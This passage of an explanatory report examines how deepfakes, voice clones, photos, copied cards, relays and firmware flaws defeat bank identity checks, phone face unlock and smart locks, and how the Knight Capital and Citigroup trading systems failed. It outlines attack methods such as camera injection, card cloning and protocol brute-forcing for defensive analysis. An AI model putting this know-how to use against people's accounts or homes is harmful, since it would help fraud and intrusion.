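| Depth sensing | Distance to many points on the face | Stops flat pictures, but a mask has depth too | Little help if the attacker can replace the depth data as well |
| Random challenge | Response to an unpredictable request | Stops photos and old recordings | Stops old recordings, but a live face swap can respond |
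| Device and camera attestation | Whether the phone, app and camera are genuine | No help, because the camera is genuine | Can expose altered phones and substitute cameras |
| Session signals | Repeated devices, virtual cameras, odd timing | Can expose repeated attempts | Can expose the attacker's software and repeated attempts |

Random challenges protect against recordings. If an app asks for three movements in a row and picks each from five possibilities, there are 5³ = 125 sequences, so a thief with a video of one sequence has less than a 1% chance of having the right one. Live face-swap software gets around this because the thief can make the requested movements while the software draws the victim's face over their own.

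Attestation is meant to establish where the video came from. The bank sends the phone a random number, and a protected chip signs it along with a report on the state of the operating system and the app. The bank verifies the signature, and an attacker can't reuse an old reply because the number changes each time. The signed report covers the phone and the app but not necessarily every frame of video. On phones that support camera attestation, the hardware also signs the images at capture. Neither kind of attestation helps when a genuine camera films a convincing mask, and the bank still has to decide how to handle honest applicants with old phones.

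Criminals can get ready-made injection software. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by the security training company Brightside, cites MIT Technology Review's reporting on roughly two dozen Telegram channels that offered stolen face data, deepfake generators and virtual cameras for getting past identity checks. The post also repeats vendors' estimates that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, but warns that the firms behind such numbers sell deepfake detection and that their methods aren't comparable. Even if the estimates are right, they don't measure how many deepfake attempts succeed.

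### Dozens of false accounts at ABN AMRO

A criminal case in Amsterdam gives firmer evidence that these methods work on a real bank. In March 2026, a court heard that a Dutch man had used doctored images of his own face to open 46 ABN AMRO accounts in other people's names (DutchNews.nl, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). The bank asked applicants for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Some of the documents he used came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID, supposedly for verification.

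The man told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said that he had photographed himself on his computer for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over the computer remotely and generated the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

In June the court convicted the 34-year-old and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. By then the number of accounts had risen to 47, according to *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), the news aggregator Drimble's summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

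The man sentenced in the ABN AMRO case may not have worked alone. In October 2026, police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*. The article doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which fits the ABN AMRO case. ABN AMRO went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document.

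According to Brightside, the man used face-swap software to blend his own features with the portrait on each document. It isn't publicly known whether he uploaded the pictures or injected them into the camera feed. The fix depends on which he did, because an app can simply stop accepting uploads, whereas blocking injection requires attestation and session checks. Brightside concludes that ABN AMRO's process was good at checking whether two faces matched but poor at checking whether a live person was present. This is plausible, but Brightside is an outsider and inferred it from the fact that the fakes passed.

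The fraud came to light because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. According to Brightside, a human reviewer noticed it. The mismatch was obvious to a person, but the matcher only computes a similarity score, and a blended face can contain enough of the woman's features to exceed the threshold while still looking like a man.

Comparing applications with one another might have exposed the scheme sooner. If every selfie contained some of the same man's face, the selfies probably resembled one another, as well as the photos on the stolen documents. But a large search produces too many false matches. If matching software confuses one pair of strangers in a million, searching five million existing customers would produce about five false matches for every honest applicant, which no bank could investigate. Searching only the last 20,000 applicants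 would produce one false match for every fifty applicants, which is more manageable. The bank could narrow the search further by first checking applications from the same phone or postal address.

The fraud continued for months, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money, among other things. The court ordered the man to pay ABN AMRO a little over €13,000, up from the €6,240 that prosecutors had requested in March, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). This comes to about €280 for each of the 47 accounts, but it covers only what the man owes the bank and is probably a poor guide to the losses of people who sent money to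 those accounts.

Hong Kong police arrested a similar group of eight people in April 2025, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks. The group had merged their own faces with the photos on stolen identity cards and used 21 of the cards in 44 applications for bank accounts, of which about 30 succeeded. That success rate of roughly 68% is alarming, but it comes from a group that was good enough to continue for some time, and it doesn't separate the face check from the rest of the application process. Another bank can't use it to predict how its own liveness check would perform.

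Dutch officials had heard of attacks on face recognition before the ABN AMRO fraud. In April 2024, De Telegraaf's *Gezicht is niet meer van jou* (2024) described hackers who copied people's faces and emptied their bank accounts, mainly in Asia. It included a warning that criminals might eventually be able to use photos and videos made elsewhere, without malware on the victim's phone. The next month, the finance minister told parliament that the reported attack had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024). Within a year or so, a man was using altered photos, without malware, to open new accounts at ABN AMRO rather than empty existing ones.

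Identity documents are also fairly easy to get. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 people in the Netherlands, 47% of young adults and 35% of people aged 35 and over kept a copy of their identity document online, for instance in email or cloud storage, according to ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking*. Anyone who breaks into such an account gets the portrait that a face match will later use as its reference.

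### Phones that open to a printed photo

When a customer logs into a banking app with face unlock, the phone compares the face with a stored template and sends the app only the result, so the bank never receives the image. The bank relies on the phone's manufacturer both to match the face and to check that it belongs to a live person.

Many manufacturers do this badly. The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and a printed photo of the owner unlocked 133 of them, or 64%. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, gives the rate for each full year:

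| Year of test | Phones that a printed photo unlocked |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 53% |
| 2024 | 72% |
| 2025 | 63% |

These are shares of the models that Which? chose to test, so they don't show how many phones in use have the weakness, and a different choice of models each year may explain part of the rise and fall. The affected brands include Samsung, Motorola, OnePlus, Oppo and Xiaomi. Most of the phones take a flat picture with an ordinary camera and cannot measure depth. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots to map the face in three dimensions and is much harder to trick. Better software can also solve the problem. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use it with a flat image and meet Android's highest biometric standard, Class 3. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones also passed the test, which the S25 range had failed.

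A photo that unlocks a phone usually doesn't unlock the owner's bank account. Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet detect weaker face recognition systems and ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead, though some banking apps may not make this check. Fairphone, one of the affected manufacturers, told Which? that Android blocks its lowest class of face recognition from financial apps. The greater danger seems to come from outside the banking app.

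A thief who gets to the phone's home screen can read text messages, which may include a bank's one-time login codes. They can also use the owner's email to reset passwords for other services, and look in Google Wallet for recent purchases and the last four digits of the cards. These details can make a call from a fake bank employee more convincing. The photo gallery may contain a picture of the owner's passport, which a thief could use as a starting point for opening an account like those at ABN AMRO.

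Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or more than four hours without use, which limits the time a thief has. Speight advises owners of phones with weak face unlock to turn it off and use a fingerprint or a PIN. A separate PIN on the SIM card also stops a thief from receiving the bank's codes by moving the card to another phone.

### How a voice becomes a score

Voice checks follow much the same steps as face checks. At enrolment, the customer repeats a phrase several times or, with permission, the bank collects speech from ordinary calls. A neural network turns the recordings into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that reflects features such as pitch, rhythm and the resonances of the throat and mouth. On a later call, the network produces a new list from the caller's speech, and software computes a score for how similar the two lists are, often with the same cosine formula as for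 faces. If the score exceeds the threshold, the bank treats the caller as the customer.

Some voice checks require a fixed phrase, and others run in the background during a conversation. A fixed phrase makes the comparison easier because the sounds are always the same, but it also means a thief needs to record only that phrase. Asking for random digits or words defeats a simple recording, just as asking for a random head movement does in a face check.

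Voice cloning weakens that defence, because a speech generator can produce any words in a voice it has learned from a sample. Developers train the generator to preserve the features that distinguish one speaker from another, which are the same features that a voiceprint summarises. Some cloning systems use a speaker-recognition network to describe the voice they copy. A good clone is therefore likely to get a high score.

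The bank can't rely on the threshold to separate clones from customers. Suppose a customer usually scores 0.85 but only 0.68 with a heavy cold, and a clone scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.80 rejects both the clone and the customer with a cold, while a threshold of 0.65 accepts both. As with faces, the bank needs a separate test of whether the speech comes from a live person.

It is harder to tell a live person from a fake over the telephone. There is no depth to measure and usually no camera, and an ordinary phone line removes some of the high frequencies that might carry traces of synthesis. A thief can play a cloned voice into a handset or feed it directly into the call, and the bank receives much the same sound either way. Software can look for artefacts of synthetic speech, but a detector trained on older generators may miss new voices, so the bank has to test it against current ones. Information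 about the call itself may be more dependable. The bank can check whether the number has recently moved to a new SIM card, or ask the caller to approve the request in an app on a phone the bank already knows.

People can't reliably detect a cloned voice by listening either. EBA's *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), a warning to consumers, lists unnatural intonation, missing pauses and overly smooth speech as signs of a cloned voice, but adds that AI-generated speech can also sound very natural. Someone who listens for a robotic voice may trust a good clone more because it lacks those flaws.

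### The theft from Fideuram

The largest of these thefts succeeded by deceiving a person. Fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, in a scheme that began in February 2026, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Both banks declined to comment when the story appeared in September.

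Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters then phoned him, using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm to confirm the instruction. Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

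A voiceprint or face check on Molesini would not have helped, because he was the real chairman and gave the order himself. These checks can establish who is giving an instruction but not whether someone has deceived that person.

Molesini did receive what looked like confirmation from a second person. However, the fraudsters supplied it, so it was nearly worthless as evidence. The value of a confirmation depends on how much likelier it is when the request is genuine than when it is false:

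P(confirmation | genuine) / P(confirmation | false)

Suppose Molesini had thought the request equally likely to be real or fraudulent. A real lawyer would confirm a genuine request perhaps 95% of the time, and a fraudster posing as the lawyer would confirm a false one perhaps 90% of the time. Because these rates are so close, a confirmation raises the probability that the request is genuine only from 50% to 51%. If Molesini had instead called Messina on a number already in the company's records, a fraudster might have answered 1% of the time, and a confirmation would have raised the probability to 99%. More importantly, Messina would most likely have said that he had sent no message.

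A callback must use a channel independent of the original request, so the number has to come from the bank's own records, not from the message or the caller. Brightside, which sells training in handling fraudulent calls, recommends callbacks for any request to move money, approval by more than one person, and a waiting period for unusual requests. This advice doesn't depend on the company's product, and it works however good the fake voice is. A callback can still fail if thieves have redirected the number, and a second approver adds little if they only ask the chairman whether he gave the order.

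A bank can program its payment system to hold large transfers to new foreign accounts until a second employee has called the supposed requester and recorded the result. It shouldn't leave the decision to call to someone who believes that the chief executive needs urgent help, and even the chairman shouldn't be able to waive the requirement.

Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. According to Reuters' sources, authorities in China, Portugal and Italy worked together to recover about €53 million, and some €36 million is still missing. That leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The missing money passed through a network of overseas accounts and into cryptocurrencies, where nobody has been able to trace it. Even a one-day hold on the first transfer might have given the bank time to find the fraud before the rest of the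 money left. In an earlier Italian case, fraudsters imitated a minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, but the authorities later recovered all of it.

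## How are smart locks opened by the wrong people?

Many front door locks now use face recognition, much as banking apps do. But these locks usually accept other credentials as well as a face, and an intruder can choose whichever is easiest to fake, copy or steal.

### Several ways in, one bolt

A smart lock has a motor that moves the bolt and a small computer that controls the motor. The computer accepts several kinds of proof that someone may enter. IT之家's *京东京造推出G70Pro双摄掌静脉智能门锁* (2026) reports that JD.com's own brand launched a lock in October 2026 that opens with a palm, face, fingerprint, code, card or phone app. *2026年值得关注的智能门锁技术及功能赛道* (2026), by the market research firm AVC (奥维云网), describes a lock from one of China's best-selling series that can be opened in ten ways. The inspection rules of Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局), *智能门锁产品质量监督抽查实施规范* (2024), also cover locks that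 recognise irises, finger veins and voices.

| Way in | What the lock checks | Does it use AI? | How the wrong person gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or palm | Similarity to a stored template | Yes, a trained model usually computes the score | A fake, or a chance match |
| Fingerprint | Similarity to a stored print | Sometimes | A fake finger |
| Phone or watch | A secret key on the device, sometimes its distance | No | A relay, a stolen phone or a software flaw |
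| Card | A number or secret on a chip | No | A copied card |
| Code | The digits | No | Watching, guessing or an old code |
| Cloud account | A password, checked by the maker's server | No | A stolen password or an intercepted command |
| Mechanical key | The shape of the key | No | Picking, drilling or a copied key |

An AI assistant with access to the cloud account is one more way in.

A better face check does little for a lock with a weak card. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of fooling the face check, a 30% chance of copying the card and a 1% chance of guessing the code. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them works is

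1 − (0.98 × 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 32%.

A perfect face check would lower this only to 31%, whereas switching off the card would lower it to 3%.

Some locks can require two proofs of identity. Philips' *人脸识别智能门锁* (2023) describes a lock with a mode that requires any two of a face, fingerprint, code and card. In the example, the easiest pair for an attacker would be the card and the face, with a success rate of 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6%. But the resident then has to carry a card or type a code, which makes a face lock much less convenient.

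### The 2026 test of 30 locks

In spring 2026, the consumer associations of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 smart locks from 20 brands. Photos opened three of them, according to the OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China*, and copied cards opened 12, according to SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo*. Not every lock came with a card, so the failure rate among locks with cards was higher than 12 in 30. 新浪网's *2026年智能门锁推荐* (2026), a buying guide labeled as AI-generated, gives some of the missing totals.

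| Fault | Models with the fault | Models that could have had it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied card opened the lock | 12 | 19 that came with a card | 63% |
| The lock sent passwords and unlocking commands unencrypted | 3 | 27 that can go online | 11% |
| A flat photo opened the lock | 3 | Not stated | Between 10% and about 25% |

The guide's counts of 12 and three match the other reports, but the totals of 19 and 27 deserve some caution because AI wrote the text.

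None of these accounts gives the number of models with face recognition. If all 30 had it, the failure rate was 10%. AVC found face recognition on 41.5% of the smart locks that traditional online shops sold in China in the first quarter of 2026. At that share, about 12 of the 30 would have had it, and the failure rate would be 25%. The real rate is probably in between, because face recognition is more common on expensive locks and the tested models cost 936 to 4,500 yuan. The average smart lock in China sold for 996 yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 今报在线's *入户门消费投诉逐年攀升* (2026). About two-thirds of those sold online cost less than 1,000 yuan, so the results may not hold for the cheapest models.

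According to 新浪网, the testers took the photo with an infrared camera, which narrows the threat. Many locks light the visitor's face with infrared so that they work in the dark, and a picture on a phone screen looks quite different from a face through an infrared camera. An intruder might therefore need to photograph the resident with special equipment instead of using a picture from social media. Phones seem easier to trick. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* reports a consumer test in which an ordinary photo of the owner fooled 92 of the 133 models.

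The faults were concentrated in fewer than half of the 30 models. The table contains 18 failures, but 今报在线 counts only 13 models with security problems, which would leave 17 with none of these faults. The 今报在线 article is an advertisement for a lock maker, though its count fits the brands that 新浪网 names. All but one of the brands with a photo or encryption failure also had cards that were copied, and one brand had all three faults.

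China's market regulator had already found face-recognition locks that opened to photographs, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s ‘Smart Locks’ Are Vulnerable to Hackers, CCTV Reports*. Sixth Tone's *China’s ‘Smart Locks’ Not So Smart After All, Report Says* describes an earlier China Consumers Association test of 29 locks, which found security risks in 85.7% of those that opened with a card. That is higher than the 63% in 2026, but the two tests may have counted different things as a risk.

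Fake fingerprints may be a bigger weakness than photos. South China Morning Post's *Are smart locks safe* reports that fake fingerprints opened 32 of 36 locks in another Chinese consumer test. The accounts of the 2026 test don't mention fake fingers, although AVC found fingerprint readers on 98.9% of the locks in its online sales data. Newer sensors may resist fakes better, but the photo and card results don't show whether they do.

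### Why a lower threshold opens the door faster

Wei Mingran, a deputy director at a Chinese smart-home testing centre, told Chinese media that some companies put speed and ease of use ahead of security. SAYS quotes him as saying, "Lowering the threshold makes the door open faster." The centre belongs to the China Household Electric Appliance Research Institute, according to 北京晚报's *故障困人、异常开启* (2024).

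The delay probably arises because a lock checks camera frames one after another and opens at the first one that passes. Suppose it checks five frames a second. With a low threshold, 90% of the resident's frames might pass, and the door would open after about 0.2 seconds on average. A stricter threshold might pass only 30% of them, for an average wait of about 0.7 seconds. The lower threshold saves the resident half a second, but every frame is also another chance for a fake to pass. If 1% of a fake's frames pass, someone who holds it up for ten seconds has a 39% chance of getting in. If 0.01% pass, the chance is 0.5%. These figures are rough because the frames aren't really independent, as with repeated attempts at a bank's liveness check.

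Wei's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A lower matching threshold would let in more relatives and strangers, but it wouldn't explain why photos open the locks, since a good copy of a face passes the matcher anyway, as it does at a bank. For a photo to work, the liveness check must be weak or missing, or the maker must have lowered that check's threshold too. SAYS's report of Wei's remarks doesn't distinguish between the two thresholds.

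Lock makers have a commercial reason to favour speed, because buyers can notice it in a shop but can't see the match threshold. AVC's guide, for example, promotes a lock that recognises a face in half a second. In 北京晚报, Wei advises buyers to consult official inspections and consumer tests, because a lock's quality is hard to judge from its appearance or a salesperson's description.

A face-recognition lock can also open for the wrong person when nobody is trying to fool it. Philips claims that its two-camera lock wrongly recognises at most 0.0001% of faces, or one in a million. The lock starts its face check whenever something stays within 0.8 metres, so it may check couriers and neighbours as well as residents. If the rate applies to each comparison, four residents have registered their faces, and five other people approach the door each day, the lock makes 7,300 comparisons a year between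 those people and the residents. It then has about a 0.7% chance of opening for a non-resident in that year, and 100,000 such locks would produce about 730 wrongful openings.

SAYS mentions a delivery rider who unexpectedly unlocked a customer's door while dropping off food, but doesn't explain how. *电子门锁靠谱吗* (2024) reports that the two most prominent complaints about electronic locks in a 2024 warning by the China Consumers Association were doors that open abnormally and faults that trap people.

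### Do 3D faces and palm veins help?

Some locks map the face with invisible dots, as Apple's Face ID does, and should therefore reject a flat photo. Philips claims in *人脸识别智能锁* (2023) that this method stops photos, videos and model heads. Philips's two-camera lock instead estimates depth by comparing the two views. Depth alone can't stop a well-made mask, so the claim about model heads should be tested separately.

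Palm-vein readers shine near-infrared light at the hand. Blood in the veins absorbs more of the light than the surrounding tissue does, so the veins appear as dark lines, and software compares their pattern with a stored one. Vein patterns are harder to steal than fingerprints, which people leave on glasses and door handles. Palm-vein locks made up 13.9% of smart lock sales in traditional online shops in China in the first quarter of 2026, according to AVC data in DoNews' *2026年智能锁十大品牌排行榜与人脸识别选购指南* (2026).

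Vein patterns can be copied. In 2018, the German researchers Jan Krissler and Julian Albrecht fooled commercial vein scanners with a wax hand containing a copied vein pattern. They had to photograph a hand with a modified camera and experiment for weeks, which is far more work than copying a poorly secured access card.

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Xthings presented the Ultraloq Bolt Sense, a lock that combines 3D face recognition with a palm-vein reader. The company says the combination is meant to be more secure than traditional biometric unlocking, according to MacRumors' *CES 2026* (2026). If the lock requires both scans, an intruder has to fake both. But MacRumors suggests that the palm scan is a backup for when face recognition fails. If so, either scan opens the door, which makes the lock more reliable but gives an intruder a second way to get in.

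Independent reviewers have mostly not tested whether smart locks can be fooled. The Smart Home Hookup's *Ultimate Smart Lock Review 2026* (2026) compares 12 new locks that use palms, faces or phone distance, and measures speed, errors and convenience. A lock can do well on all three and still open to a fake. The photo tests in China are more relevant to security. They support the general advice to choose a lock that measures depth, but they don't verify the claims that Philips and Xthings make for particular models.

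### Cards that anyone nearby can copy

Many smart locks come with a plastic card as a spare key. The lock powers and reads a chip in the card by radio from a few centimetres away. Wei told reporters that some of these cards use weak encryption and that someone close by can copy them without touching them.

A simple key card sends the same identifying number every time, so an attacker who reads that number can program it into a blank card and open the lock. A secure card uses a secret that never leaves its chip to compute a reply to a new random number each time, as a phone does in attestation. A recorded reply is therefore useless later. This protection fails if the cipher is so weak that an attacker can work out the secret from the replies.

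In March 2024, researchers including Ian Carroll and Lennert Wouters disclosed that someone with a single card from a hotel, even an expired one, could forge a pair of cards to open every Saflok door in the building. The flaws affected more than three million locks made by dormakaba. By then, over a year after the researchers had told the company, hotels had updated or replaced about 36% of the locks. The work was slow because staff had to update or replace every lock and change the hotel's card system.

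Homeowners can fix this more easily by switching off card unlocking, which the consumer associations recommend, according to 新浪网. They can still unlock the door with a fingerprint, a code or the app.

### Relay attacks and ultra-wideband

Phone keys usually have much better encryption than cheap cards, but a relay attack doesn't have to break it. One thief near the door and another near the owner pass along the messages that the lock and the phone exchange by Bluetooth, a short-range radio standard.

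In 2022, Sultan Qasim Khan of the security company NCC Group demonstrated such a relay against a Tesla car and a home smart lock. His equipment added a delay of as little as eight thousandths of a second, too short for an ordinary Bluetooth lock to recognise as suspicious. Signal strength isn't a reliable measure of distance either, because the thief can transmit a stronger signal.

Ultra-wideband radio sends very short pulses, so the lock can measure how long a signal takes to reach the phone and return. If *T* is the total time, *t* the time the phone needs to reply and *c* the speed of light, the distance is

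*d* = *c* × (*T* − *t*) / 2.

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A delay of eight thousandths of a second would make the phone appear to be about 1,200 kilometres away. Even a perfect relay can't carry a signal faster than light, so it can't make a distant phone seem close.

A thief might instead try to fake an early reply. Ultra-wideband systems make this difficult by using pulse sequences that an outsider can't predict. But in 2022, researchers from ETH Zurich and TU Darmstadt shortened the distances that Apple's ultra-wideband chips measured, in some cases from 12 metres to zero, with a success rate of up to 4%. Requiring several consistent measurements before a lock opens makes the attack less likely to work. If the lock required three and the attempts were independent, the attack would succeed at most 0.04³ = 0.0064% of the time.

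Consumer Reports' *The Aqara Smart Lock U400 Detects When You Get Home* (2026) describes the first ultra-wideband lock on the market, which opens when an authorised phone or watch comes within a few feet. The lock also measures direction so it doesn't unlock each time a resident walks through the hallway. Older hands-free locks often relied on the phone's satellite location and could unlock when the owner was several hundred feet away.

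Ultra-wideband can measure accurately how far away a phone is, but it can't identify who is carrying it. Apple's Express Mode lets an iPhone or Apple Watch open the lock without a face scan, so a thief who steals the phone and knows the address may be able to walk in until the owner cancels the key. The U400 can also be opened with a fingerprint, a keypad, tap-to-unlock, an app or a mechanical key, and ultra-wideband doesn't make any of these methods safer.

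### Flaws in shared firmware

Different brands of lock can run much the same firmware, the software built into the device. In *Say Friend and Enter*, Aronsky, Strovinsky and Telem (2024) of Aleph Security examined a lock with firmware from the company Sciener and TTLock, the phone app that controls it. They found several flaws that together made the encryption much less useful.

The owner of a rental flat can send a visitor a digital key meant to work only during their stay. In one lock that researchers studied, only the visitor's app enforced this limit. The app also received secrets that never changed, so a technically skilled guest could save them and open the lock weeks later. Only resetting the lock would stop this. In a safer design, the lock checks the expiry date itself, and a digital signature prevents the guest from altering it.

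Other flaws let someone in without a guest key. The lock accepted some unencrypted messages, and an attacker could make the app use an older protocol with almost no encryption. An attacker who had intercepted one of the owner's attempts to open the door then had to guess a number with 65,536 possible values. The lock allowed unlimited guesses without changing the number, and the researchers could send about 30 a second, so they could open it in at most 40 minutes and typically in 20. Without the intercepted message, the search would take up to a year, which they considered impractical.

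After about five wrong guesses on its keypad, the same lock sounded an alarm and refused further codes for a while, which made guessing impractical even with a shortcut. A similar limit on radio replies, with a new number after five errors, would have cut the chance of success to 5 in 65,536 per round, or less than 0.01%. The designers seem to have expected guessing only at the keypad.

An update from Sciener would have to reach each lock through the app or the brand that sold it, and a buyer may not know whose firmware is inside. In the 2026 Chinese test, three of the 27 models that can go online still sent passwords and unlocking commands without encryption. Anyone able to read that traffic could copy the password and use it from elsewhere. TLS, the standard web encryption, would have prevented this.

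### A padlock that collects fingerprints

A compromised lock can also endanger other devices. *Fingerprint Theft Using Smart Padlocks* (Kerrison, 2024) describes the "droplock", a fingerprint padlock that an attacker has reprogrammed and left for people to find. When someone puts a finger on the reader to try to open it, the padlock sends the print by radio to the attacker nearby.

Kerrison, of James Cook University in Singapore, reprogrammed new padlocks of one model wirelessly, without opening the case. The padlock checked updates with a checksum, which detects accidental damage to a file, but anyone who changes the file can calculate a new checksum. A digital signature would have prevented this, because only the maker has the key to create one. The fingerprint chip also sent its images unencrypted. Phones that meet Android's stronger security classes match fingerprints in a protected part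 of the device, where ordinary software can't read the images.

Kerrison then bought four more models to see how widespread the risk might be. The five cost between $22 and $100, and one of them used the TTLock platform. He didn't repeat the full attack on the other four, so the study demonstrated the theft on only one model and estimated the risk for the rest. He reported the flaws to the first padlock's maker by May 2022 and had received only automatic replies when he published the study in August 2024.

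A stolen fingerprint is a lasting problem because its owner can't change it like a password. Still, the thief has to make a fake finger from the image, find out whose fingerprint it is and get to something it opens. That might be a phone with a banking app, but a front door could be easier, since many locks accepted fake fingers in the earlier Chinese test.

### How burglars usually get in

Most burglars don't need any of these techniques. Crime surveys in England and Wales have long found that burglars mostly come in through doors, often by forcing the lock or finding the door unlocked. A smart lock that locks itself may therefore prevent more burglaries than its software flaws make possible, if it is also physically strong. In *Best and Worst Door Locks of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed*, Consumer Reports rates locks on resistance to picking, drilling and kicking, and tells readers to avoid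 three of them.

Researchers demonstrated the attacks on cards, phones and firmware in laboratories, and their studies don't count burglaries. Digital entry is also harder to count than forced entry because it leaves no broken frame, and a victim may assume that someone forgot to lock up. It is easiest for people who already have some access, such as a former tenant with an old guest key or a cleaner who can hold the spare card for a minute. A household can reduce that risk by deleting old users, resetting the lock after a change of tenant and turning off unlocking methods that nobody uses.

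## How do trading systems fail without an attacker?

A trading program can send thousands of wrong orders in a few seconds without anyone attacking it, and other firms' programs may react to those orders. A software update that missed one server caused one well-documented failure, and a number typed into the wrong box caused another.

### From signal to exchange

An automated order starts with a signal, such as a model's forecast that a share will rise or a customer's request to buy it. Software then determines what to trade and how much. It usually splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, because one large order would move the price to the firm's disadvantage. Pre-trade checks compare the orders with limits on price, size and the firm's total exposure, and block any that exceed them. A program called a router sends the rest to exchanges, which match them with other traders'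 orders.

The exchange reports each completed trade, and the firm's software subtracts it from what is left of the parent order. If those reports don't reach the program that creates the child orders, the program may keep sending child orders after the parent order is complete.

The loss from a fault is roughly

*r* × *l* × *T*,

where *r* is the number of trades per second, *l* the average loss on each and *T* the time until someone stops the program. When a router at the US broker Knight Capital malfunctioned in 2012, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. That is only about $115 per trade. A person who made the same mistake once a minute would have lost about $5,000.

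### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written new router code for it. The router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the code to only seven of them, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading. Nobody checked the technician's work. The eighth server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

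Two earlier decisions made this omission dangerous. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without a limit. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but the router didn't receive that information.

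Knight's router traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees noticed large positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would probably have stopped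 the trading almost at once.

Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Most importantly, Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies at one of its trading groups, but not for the router. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send wrong orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

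Knight's failure involved conventional software, not machine learning, but the lesson still applies to learned models because a check on outgoing orders works regardless of how the software chose them. Such a check may matter even more for a learned model, because an engineer can read old code and find a missing counter but can't easily find a mistake among a neural network's parameters. Going back to an earlier model can also make things worse if one of its inputs has changed meaning since, as Knight's flag had.

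### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order form had separate boxes for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. At $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of shares worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

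The trader checked the total, but a price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

A warning window then listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The soft block on the basket's total value should have been the clearest warning, but without market data its message gave no figure. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

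| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped the order | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold about $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the orders. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost about $48 million. The damage would probably have been far greater if the trading algorithm hadn't been set to spread the sales over the whole day. Firms use such schedules mainly to get a better price, but this one also gave the trader time to find the mistake.

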